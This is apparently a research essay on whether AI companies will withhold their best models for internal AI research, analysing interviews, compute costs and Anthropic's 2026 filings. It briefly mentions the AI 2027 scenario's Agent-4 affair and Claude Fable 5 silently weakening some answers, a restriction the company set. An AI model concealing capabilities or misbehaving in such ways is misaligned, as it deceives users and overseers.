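In the interviews by Field and colleagues, Participant 23, a startup founder, made the clearest case against expecting secrecy. The founder thought researchers overrate the chance of secret internal models because their main concern is superintelligence, while the companies have to "raise another $20 billion every year". Investors want revenue growth, and a company that withholds its best model while rivals sell theirs may lose customers.

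Participant 4, a researcher at a frontier company, argued that AI companies have a strong incentive to sell their models to people who can find valuable uses for them, because the companies understand AI much better than they understand other fields. A drug company, for example, may get more from a model than its developer could by trying to become a drug company. This argument is strongest for models that are useful in many fields. A company has less reason to sell a system whose main strength is designing AI experiments, because the most likely buyers include its competitors.

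Competition may also be stronger than *AI 2027* assumed. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but when the AI Futures Project graded its forecasts, it judged the real lead among the top American companies to be closer to zero to two months. If AI improved at twice the ordinary pace and companies released models only when a rival caught up, as OpenBrain does, a two-month lead would allow a gap of about four months of ordinary progress. The leads in the scenario would allow 6 to 18 months. The four-month figure assumes that the rival sells its model. If every company kept its best system internal, the public could be far behind all of them even if the companies were very close to one another.

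People with contacts inside the companies provide another, weaker check. *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes early knowledge of model capabilities as an important but secondary kind of inside information. One of its main examples is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining about seven months before release. If insiders had routinely worked with far stronger models, one might expect this kind of knowledge to rank higher. But the author says they usually get no private information about this, so the post is not evidence that there was little to know.

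The gap could also be small even if companies withhold their models, provided that AI doesn't improve very fast. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, most often a shortage of computing power. Seventeen participants expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, so at least eight held both views. They may have expected long lags, but they doubted the very fast progress that makes the gap so large in *AI 2027*.

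Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known proponents of the view that progress will be slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations need time to adopt new methods and learn where those methods are reliable. They also doubt that AI could suddenly improve itself into superintelligence. The essay is mainly about AI's effects on society, but its view of progress matters here because if the pace m stays near 1, the gap is no bigger than the release lag.

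In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They agreed that the AI of the time was a normal technology, but that much more general AI would not be if it arrived soon. They also supported more transparency from AI companies and thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. Both groups thought a secret intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research) would be bad, and they wanted governments to watch for one. They disagreed mainly about how likely one was in the near future.

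### How independent are the forecasts?

Aschenbrenner's essay predates *AI 2027*, so it can't have borrowed from the scenario. Stix and colleagues published in the same month as *AI 2027* and cite it in a footnote about when very capable AI might arrive. Their argument for why companies would withhold models relies on other sources, including ones on the value of automated research and the economics of markets in which the leader takes most of the profit. Their report is therefore the closest to an independent forecast that companies will keep models internal for commercial advantage. The AI Frontiers commentary does not mention *AI 2027*, but it came out almost five months later and makes much the same argument about helping competitors.

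The interviews are harder to classify. On the interviewer's list, the question about whether participants had read *AI 2027* came before the questions about deployment. Those who didn't know the scenario heard a short description of AI progressing from research assistant to superintelligence during 2027. The description didn't mention OpenBrain withholding its models, so it was more likely to affect their views on speed than on release. Participants who had read the scenario already knew about both the fast progress and the withheld models. Two people mentioned internal-only models as a milestone before the interviewer raised deployment, which suggests that the idea was circulating among researchers but doesn't show where these two got it.

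*AI 2040* adds little independent evidence, even for the years before its international deal. It comes from the same organisation as *AI 2027* and, according to Astral Codex Ten, starts in a similar timeline. Its later date for superintelligence is partly a presentational choice. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, in August 2026 that the team was uncertain about timing and wanted its scenarios to cover different years. Larsen, who led the project, did have a median of 2030, but Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner.

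CFG informally consulted existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and held structured sessions with its own group of outside experts. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five possible futures for testing policies. The futures are meant to contrast with one another, so an outcome that appears in one of them is not a forecast.

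Most of the forecasts, even those that developed separately, assume that AI will become so useful for AI research that a company gains more by keeping its best model than by selling it. If that assumption is wrong, most of them will be wrong too. Aschenbrenner's is an exception because it could come true through government secrecy alone.

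## When would keeping the best model pay more than selling it?

An AI company decides how much of its computing power to sell, which model to sell, and what price to charge. It could use 90 percent of its chips for research and still sell its best model to anyone who will pay enough for time on the other 10 percent. Or it could use most of its chips to serve customers but offer them only last year's model. The capability gap would be larger in the second case, even though customers would get far more computing power.

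### Why a chip shortage isn't enough

A company without enough computing power to serve every customer can reduce demand by raising the price, though many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed gave such a shortage as a reason for secrecy. Suppose the company has enough chips to serve 1,000 firms and 10,000 want access. It can raise the price until only 1,000 are still interested, and those firms will generally pay more for the best model than for an older one that needs as many chips.

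There are already signs of this kind of rationing. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the trading firm Jane Street had an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an "Ultrafast mode" of GPT-5.6 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). Jane Street could afford the contract because the firm makes far more from the model's output than it pays OpenAI.

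A compute shortage can even make customers want the best model more. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* explains this with the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a cheap one makes the good one cheaper relative to the other. Suppose a weaker model needs two hours on an H100 chip for a job that the best model finishes in one. At $2 an hour, the best model saves the customer $2. At $20 an hour, it saves $20, and its developer can charge up to that much extra.

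The best model may also be so large that each answer takes ten times as many chips as an answer from a smaller model. The company would then sell it only to customers who would pay ten times as much per answer, and offer everyone else the smaller one. A chip shortage would keep the large model off the market only if no customer would pay that much.

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* applies the shortage argument to a real case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, then its most advanced model, and gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Stratechery pointed out that Anthropic was also short of chips, and that subscribers who don't pay by usage would have made the shortage worse. The shortage would be a good reason to leave Mythos out of the subscriptions, but it doesn't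 explain why a firm willing to pay the full price for each use couldn't buy it. Refusing to sell to that firm is justified only if releasing the model causes a loss that a higher price can't cover.

### Research or sales?

The choice of how many chips to sell has its own condition. A company should move one more unit of computing power from customers to research if

value of the extra research > profit lost on sales.

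The company pays for the chips whether it sells the model or keeps it, so their cost doesn't affect the comparison. The profit it gives up by keeping the model is the revenue from selling it minus the costs that selling adds, such as customer support.

Microsoft made a similar choice when it gave many of its newest graphics chips to its own products and researchers instead of Azure, its cloud business, partly because its own software had higher margins. According to Stratechery, its finance chief told investors that Azure's growth would have been above 40 percent if it had received all the newest chips.

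In the interviews by Field and colleagues, Participant 10 estimated that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Dylan Patel puts the cost of computing power at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt (data centres are measured by the electricity they draw) and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. At the midpoint cost of $12.5 million, $100,000 of computing power would bring in up to $400,000 from customers. On these estimates, an AI company should keep the chips for its own research, which is worth $1,000,000.

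Selling the model would pay more than keeping it if the research is worth less than 40 percent of the salaries it replaces. Selling would also pay more, regardless of chip prices, if revenue per megawatt rises above $125 million. Both numbers vary in the table. The three sales figures correspond to revenue of $30 million, $50 million and $100 million per megawatt, and Dylan Patel thinks the companies are heading toward $100 million.

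| Research value of $100,000 of computing power | Sales of $240,000 | Sales of $400,000 | Sales of $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | Research | Research | Research |
| $600,000 | Research | Research | Sales |
| $400,000 | Research | Equal | Sales |
| $200,000 | Sales | Sales | Sales |

Salaries are a rough guide to the value of research. A brilliant researcher may be worth several times their pay. But a company that could suddenly run 100,000 AI researchers would never have hired that many people at full salary, and many of the AI researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

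Computing power also becomes less valuable for research as the company uses more of it. Suppose the first tenth of its chips produces research worth $1,000,000 per $100,000 of computing power, and each further tenth produces 20 percent less. The fifth tenth then produces about $410,000 and the sixth about $328,000. If selling the same $100,000 of computing power to customers brings in $400,000, the company should use half its chips for research and sell the rest. If it brings in $600,000, the company should use only three tenths for research. So even a company that values research highly will usually have some chips left for customers, and it needs a separate reason not to run its best model on those chips.

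### What does a release cost?

A company that withholds its best model can sell a trailing one instead, so what it gives up is the difference in revenue between the two. Let q be the computing power that serves customers, in megawatts. Let b be the yearly revenue per megawatt from the best model and t the revenue per megawatt from the trailing one. If D is the yearly loss from releasing the best model instead of the trailing one, withholding pays when

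D > q × (b − t).

Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and said that AI companies had used about 40 percent of their computing power to serve customers. At that share, q would be about 2,000 megawatts. If the best model earned $50 million per megawatt and the trailing model an illustrative $30 million, withholding the best model would cost $40 billion a year in lost sales, so it would pay only if D were larger than that.

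If the company moved half of those 2,000 megawatts to research, the threshold would fall to $20 billion, because a company that sells less computing power loses less by selling a worse model. A chip shortage therefore matters indirectly, by affecting how much computing power the company sells.

The best documented part of D is distillation by rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that companies doing this develop models significantly faster and spend less on training them. According to Stratechery, Anthropic and OpenAI also lose because good open models let anyone with chips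 run a useful AI service, which raises the price the two companies have to pay for chips.

None of these sources puts a dollar figure on the damage, and a company can reduce it without withholding anything. According to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, OpenAI alleged at the end of September 2026 that Moonshot was distilling its models on a wide scale. Two months later, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), relayed a Reuters report that countermeasures at OpenAI and Anthropic had made this harder and that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta. This is encouraging for companies that want to keep selling, but it also means that withholding a model achieves little while another company sells one that is nearly as good. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is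 the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation among the things Chinese companies get from American ones, partly because they think it is relatively fixable.

Rivals can also use a released model to help with their own research. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a hypothetical "fast follower" that buys access to GPT-8 and uses it to build GPT-9. The follower would take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. One reply was that companies would use their best models internally and release much weaker general models, or narrow ones.

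In June 2026 Anthropic tried a middle course between keeping a model and selling it. It released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, but limited its usefulness for developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If so little traffic risks helping rivals, a company can block it and keep almost all its sales. The gap between internal and public capability then widens for AI research, while customers with other work still get the best model.

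The restriction had other disadvantages for Anthropic. Fable 5 gave weaker answers to the affected requests without telling the user, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers reacted angrily within hours of the release. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible and had the older Opus 4.8 answer the affected requests. After this change, one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper.

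Safeguards against misuse take time as well. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that this "takes time to get right". Strict filters also make the product worse. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the change.

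### Patel's forecast

Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2026 that the drawbacks of releasing a model will grow sharply while the benefits shrink. Part of his argument is that a release requires a lot of tedious work. A company has to build filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and involve its lawyers and press office. It also has to train the model for things that AI research doesn't need, such as making animated videos or designing PowerPoint slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model, and the delay sets the company back further when research is moving faster.

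Patel also expects public opposition to grow. He thinks AI may be a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each release then threatened another group of workers, companies might fear that releasing models would provoke a harsh government response, which they would not face for private research.

Patel thinks a company would earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces the figures Patel gives from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of 2026, and more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

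Those figures measure how much computing power Anthropic sells, so they are weak evidence about which model it sells. Other estimates are mixed. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, written a few months earlier, Dylan Patel thought the share of OpenAI's computing power used for customers had risen from about a quarter in 2024 to around half or more. He believed that the companies had since begun moving chips back towards research, but he inferred this from Anthropic's revenue growing more slowly while its supply of chips kept increasing. Stronger competition could also have slowed its revenue growth.

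Some of the burdens on Patel's list are also smaller than they look. A company that sells a trailing model already needs interfaces, lawyers and cloud partners, so only the extra work for the best model counts towards D. AI systems good enough to speed up research could probably do much of this work. Secrecy also risks a backlash, as happens to OpenBrain in *AI 2027* when the newspapers learn about Agent-4.

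The forecast's most doubtful claim is that the benefits of selling the best model will fall. Dylan Patel pointed out in an earlier post that smarter models earn more from the same chips. He estimated that an H100 able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the price at the time. The benefits of selling would therefore probably rise in absolute terms, and the forecast holds only if the value of research and the harm from helping rivals rise even faster. Patel also warns that a company that keeps its best models off the market will have trouble outbidding others for chips, which would slow its research later.

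### Is research the most valuable use?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute that research will be AI's most valuable use. They first note that American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development contributed around 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research contributed about as much, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, which means giving workers more and better equipment.

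They then compare how much the economy would gain from more labour and from more research. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of the same increase in research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI that could do most jobs would therefore create far more value across the economy than in research alone.

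AI research might be special because its results improve the AI doing the research. Erdil and Barnett accept that this loop is possible, but they think progress also depends on experiments, which need chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If it were also 0.7 for AI labour and experiments, and the two were equally important to research, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up research by a factor of about five (0.5 to the power of −7/3) with a fixed supply of chips. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

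Finally, they expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research, since research requires more than abstract reasoning. By their count, only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 main tasks require abstract reasoning alone. One of the two wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will eventually match or surpass people at everything, but that this doesn't refute their argument.

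Their evidence is strongest on what is good for the economy, which isn't the same as what is profitable for one company. They note that most of the benefits of research go to people outside the company that did it, which makes research less attractive. But a company can keep those benefits from its rivals by withholding its best model, which gives it a reason for secrecy. A company could also automate ordinary work without selling its model. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* suggests that AI companies could start their own businesses and run them with internal models, though AI companies know less about most industries than their customers do.

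*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers are so well paid that replacing them is worthwhile even while AI workers are expensive to run. A few excellent ideas can also make up for many bad ones in research, whereas surgeons must make few mistakes. AI companies know their own field well, have records of past work to train on, and face little regulation when they automate it. The reply also argues that research may matter more for national power than for economic growth.

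### How much does a lead have to be worth?

The usual reason for choosing research over a larger market is that a lead compounds. Models that are better at AI research produce the next generation sooner, and that generation improves research again. Participant 8 in the interviews by Field and colleagues feared a "winner-take-all" race in which the first company to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI.

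A company that believed this would still have to compare a possible prize in the future with certain sales today. Suppose it gives up F in profit now, and the extra research raises its chance of winning a prize worth V in n years by Δ. If it discounts future money at a yearly rate r, the research pays when

Δ × V / (1 + r)^n > F.

Dwarkesh Patel gave a useful value for F in his interview with Dylan Patel. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, an AI company with 20 gigawatts would give up $200 billion a year by moving a tenth of its computing power from customers to research. The table shows how many percentage points one year of that extra research would have to add to the chance of winning. The prize sizes are only illustrations.

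| Discount rate | $10 trillion in 3 years | $10 trillion in 10 years | $2 trillion in 3 years | $2 trillion in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 5.2 | 13 | 26 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12 | 17 | 62 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 58 | 27 | Impossible |

If the extra research raised the chance of winning a $10 trillion prize by five percentage points, the company could justify it at a discount rate of up to about 36 percent if the prize were three years away, but only up to about 10 percent if it were ten years away. The reply to Erdil and Barnett is therefore most convincing if superintelligence is expected soon. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s has to assume either that the company is very patient or that the research would greatly improve its odds.

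The extra research benefits a company only if it raises the company's chance of winning. A company with a 60 percent chance gains nothing if its chance would have been 60 percent without the research. If chips limit progress as much as Erdil and Barnett suspect, the lead stops compounding and Δ, the increase in the chance of winning, could be tiny.

The same formula applies to withholding, where F is the sales lost by offering a trailing model. In the earlier example, those lost sales were $40 billion a year, a fifth of the amount in the table. At a 20 percent discount rate, a $10 trillion prize three years away would justify a year of withholding if releasing the best model would lower the company's chance of winning by just 0.7 percentage points. Executives who believe in a prize that large could easily convince themselves that a release would reduce their chances by that much.

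But V is only what the winner keeps beyond what it would have earned by coming second. Dylan Patel says that users currently get most of the value AI models create, and that OpenAI and Anthropic get much less. To earn a private prize of $10 trillion, the winner would probably have to keep a larger share of the value it creates than AI companies do today.

### What does a company get back from a release?

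A company that holds a model for a year can't then sell it at the original price. Simon Willison (2026) quotes the argument that AI companies recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If competitors catch up four months after a model is ready, a company that holds it back for three months loses three quarters of the time in which it could charge a premium.

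Customers also teach a company how people use its models. For one study of its coding tool, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, whose uses were far more varied than its own staff's could be. A company could learn some of this by selling a weaker model, but the best model has its own strengths and faults, which become clear only when people use it.

Public use helps with testing for the same reason. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says Anthropic's filters became more precise because users complained about harmless requests being blocked. Independent evaluators benefit too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists general impressions from the public deployment of Claude Opus 4.6 among its evidence about what the model could do. AdamYedidia agrees with much of Patel's case for releasing models but doubts that a trouble-free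 period of public use is strong evidence that a model can safely help build its successor.

Releases probably help with hiring too, since researchers can see how good a company's work is. There is less direct evidence for this, but Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities as one of the pressures towards openness.

Investors give a company reasons both to keep its best model and to sell it. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Patel repeats a joke that the purpose of selling AI is to persuade investors to pay for more chips to train bigger models. A company that used most of its chips for customers would look as though its research had stalled. But paying customers give investors some evidence that a model is valuable. A company that sold only a weaker model would have to convince investors that its unreleased one was worth more.

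## Can a company fund its research by selling weaker models?

An AI company that stops selling its best model still has to pay for its chips, and a company in a race needs more of them every year. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* can therefore hold only if weaker models earn enough to pay for the growing research, investors pay for research whose results aren't on sale yet, or both. Until October 2026, outsiders had to judge both conditions from leaks and estimates. Anthropic then published detailed accounts for the first time in its S-1, the registration statement American companies file before selling shares to the public.

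### Revenue is ahead of the story

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing power in 2026 and has revenue of $35 billion, or $45 billion in Dean's version. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. Its third-quarter results, from an amended filing, are in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and show revenue twelve times as high as a year earlier. The computing costs below come from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) for the first half, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) for the second quarter, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) for the third.

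| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Costs as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | Just under 60% | −$0.6 billion |

If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will finish 2026 with revenue of about $50 billion and computing costs of about $29 billion. It would have more revenue than OpenBrain and spend about a quarter less on computing. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, Parekh (2026) calculates that as recently as early 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing power for every dollar of revenue.

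The third-quarter loss looks worse than it was. According to Rijo, the company blamed it mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without those charges, the company would have made about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is even less informative, because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that this charge reflects a rise in the value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares.

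Less is known about OpenAI's finances. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion, spent $34 billion and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) puts its annualised revenue in October 2026 closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion reported earlier. That figure is one month's revenue times twelve, so the total for 2026 will be lower if sales grew during the year. Even so, two companies now have revenue on the scale that one company reaches in *AI 2027*'s scenario for 2026.

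Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns today. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Rijo says it will pay this over the next two decades, but some of the payments come early. Parekh lists $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's AI chips through Broadcom, which would average $32 billion a year, or about four fifths of what Anthropic now spends on all its computing power. Tully found that the company cannot cancel 70 percent, by value, of the main contracts in the original filing, so it would have to keep paying for chips even if the customers using them left.

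### How a third of the chips can pay for the rest

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and development in the first half of 2026, and an estimated share of less than a third on serving customers. Dean had forecast that OpenBrain would use 28 percent of its compute for customers in 2026, so the scenario was about right on this point.

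Such a small share can support the rest because serving customers has become very profitable. Dylan Patel said in August 2026 that OpenAI used to lose money on every answer from GPT-4, so it needed more money from investors as it gained customers. By his 2026 estimates, a megawatt that serves Anthropic's customers costs about $12.5 million a year and brings in up to $50 million, so it can pay for itself and three megawatts of research.

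Let c be the yearly cost of a megawatt and b the yearly revenue from one that serves customers. To cover the whole computing bill, the company has to give customers at least

c / b of its computing power.

This share is 25 percent if each megawatt serving customers earns $50 million, and 42 percent if it earns $30 million, the illustrative figure used earlier for a trailing model. A company that gave customers a third of its chips would need $37.5 million from each of those megawatts, so the trailing model would leave it short even before covering salaries. It could make up the difference by serving more customers, but that would take chips away from research.

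Anthropic's accounts fit Dylan Patel's view that AI companies are moving chips from customers to research as self-improving AI gets closer. The company's computing costs rose by about 75 percent between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by 47 percent. But the expensive short-term contracts would produce the same pattern even if the split of chips between customers and research had not changed.

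### What Anthropic earned without its best model

The second quarter of 2026 was a rough test of the trailing-model strategy. Only selected organisations had Mythos, and most customers were buying weaker models until Fable 5 came out in June. Revenue still more than doubled from the previous quarter.

Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', as people disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip. If he is right about quality, customers cared how Claude compared with other products they could buy, and had no reason to compare it with a model inside Anthropic.

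Two quarters are too short a period to answer the question, particularly because demand for coding tools was growing so quickly that it may have hidden the cost of withholding Mythos. Anthropic also held the model back for only a couple of months. Over a full year, the result would depend heavily on how quickly the older model lost value. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what AI companies can charge even if few customers switch to them, which would hurt an older model most once a free one was nearly as good.

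It would also depend on how many customers insist on the best model available. Mowshowitz's explanation of the slowdown suggests that many do, although Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code because of its cost.

### A budget for one year

How far could revenue fall during a year of selling only trailing models before a company needed new capital? The following budget starts from Anthropic's third-quarter results, multiplied by four. Its assumptions are:

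- With its best model on sale, the company would earn $68 billion a year.
- Computing power costs $40 billion. Customers use a third of it ($13 billion) and research uses the rest ($27 billion).
- All other cash costs come to $21 billion. This follows from the adjusted operating margin of 11 percent that Anthropic showed investors, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charges.
- The computing bill doesn't shrink when customers leave, because the contracts are fixed.
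- The company has about $200 billion in savings. Parekh gives $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Tully gives $122 billion. The stock-market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though a small part went to existing shareholders who were selling.
- Revenue falls on the first day and stays down all year. Taxes, interest and purchases of the company's own chips are left out.

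Let R be the revenue the company would earn with its best model on sale, E its total spending and C the savings it is willing to use. The largest share of revenue it can lose is

x = (R + C − E) / R,

up to a maximum of 100 percent.

In the second column of figures, research compute quadruples, while revenue, the cost of serving customers and other costs all double. The total computing bill rises to $134 billion, a little over three times the current rate. This is a smaller increase than the fourfold yearly growth Josh You found in Anthropic's computing costs.

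| Billions of dollars | Spending stays at the current rate | Research compute quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue with the best model on sale | 68 | 136 |
| Serving customers | 13 | 26 |
| Research compute | 27 | 108 |
| Other costs | 21 | 42 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +7 | −40 |
| Revenue it can lose without using savings | 10% | None |
| Revenue it can lose if it spends $100 billion of savings | 100% | 44% |
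| Revenue it can lose if it spends all its savings | 100% | 100% |

Without its savings, the company could absorb only a small drop in revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic's top five customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing half of their business would turn the surplus in the first column into a loss. Nearly half of the company's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models and could easily steer a dissatisfied customer towards one.

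The company's savings could cover almost any fall in sales for a year. Suppose the trailing model earned 40 percent less than the best one, as in the example of $30 million and $50 million per megawatt. In the second column, this would cost the company $54 billion, leaving it with about $106 billion at the end of the year instead of $160 billion.

Growth in research spending strains the company's finances more than withholding its best model does. If every item grew at the same rates for a second year, the company would spend almost $300 billion more than it earned, even with its best model back on sale. If that shortfall were spread evenly over the year, it would use up the $160 billion in six or seven months and the $106 billion in a little over four. After a year of withholding, the company would therefore have to ask investors for more money about two months sooner.

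The result depends heavily on the assumption that revenue doubles. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster. If revenue, serving costs and other costs tripled in the first year, the company could quadruple its research compute and fall only $6 billion short. But it might be hard to grow that fast by selling last year's model, and the fixed percentages in the table leave out this cost of withholding the newer one.

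### Would investors pay for a model nobody can buy?

The startup founder Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies that had to raise $20 billion a year could afford to keep their best models secret. The sums have since grown much larger, and Parekh says Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

But investors have often paid for research long before it earned anything. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, and outside money had to cover most of the difference. Anthropic makes a similar appeal to shareholders in its prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

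Buyers who had access to that plan, and to the figures on research spending, paid more than Anthropic had asked. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives a planned range of $70 to $78 and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The new valuation is 22 times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue, so shareholders were paying mostly for future growth. The shares closed their first day of trading 17 percent above the offer price, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

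This is good evidence that investors will finance heavy research spending at a company whose sales are growing, but much weaker evidence that they would if the company stopped selling its best models. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and most of the models behind that growth were available to anyone. Even with that growth, the valuation was about a quarter below the $2 trillion that Patience says bankers had suggested before the third-quarter figures were released.

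EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power for AI, fell by more than 30 percent in October as investors compared spending on infrastructure with revenue. According to Patience, shares in chip makers and in companies like these also dropped when the Financial Times published the lower estimate of OpenAI's revenue. Rising interest rates were another cause of the fall.

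Lenders and investors distinguished between revenue a company had under contract and revenue it hoped to earn. Patience describes how Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator with $51 million of yearly revenue, scrapped a listing that would have valued it at over $30 billion. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, still got a $1 billion loan. Patience attributes the difference to whether a creditworthy customer had already agreed to pay. A company with a secret model would have no such customer for it, and investors would have to rely on the company's own account of how good the model was.

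Withholding would probably make capital more expensive before making it unavailable. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raising $81.3 billion means selling about 5.4 percent of the company. If revenue were 40 percent lower and investors still paid 22 times revenue, the company would have to sell 9 percent. If investors also lost confidence and paid only 11 times revenue, it would have to sell 18 percent. Executives who expected to win a prize worth many trillions might accept even that, but existing shareholders would lose a large part of their claim on it.

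### What changes when the company is public

A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, so investors would notice within months if a trailing model was selling badly. Forrester expected Anthropic's listing to force it to choose between its plans for new technology and results for shareholders, and predicted that Claude Code would become cheaper to run before it became much more capable. Shareholder pressure could also lead a company to cut research instead of releasing more models, which would narrow the gap by slowing the internal model's progress.

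Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force it to release anything. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

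If shareholders wanted the revenue from a dangerous model, these arrangements would protect a decision to withhold it. They would equally protect founders who withheld a model to get ahead of their rivals, since the founders could describe either decision as responsible development. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

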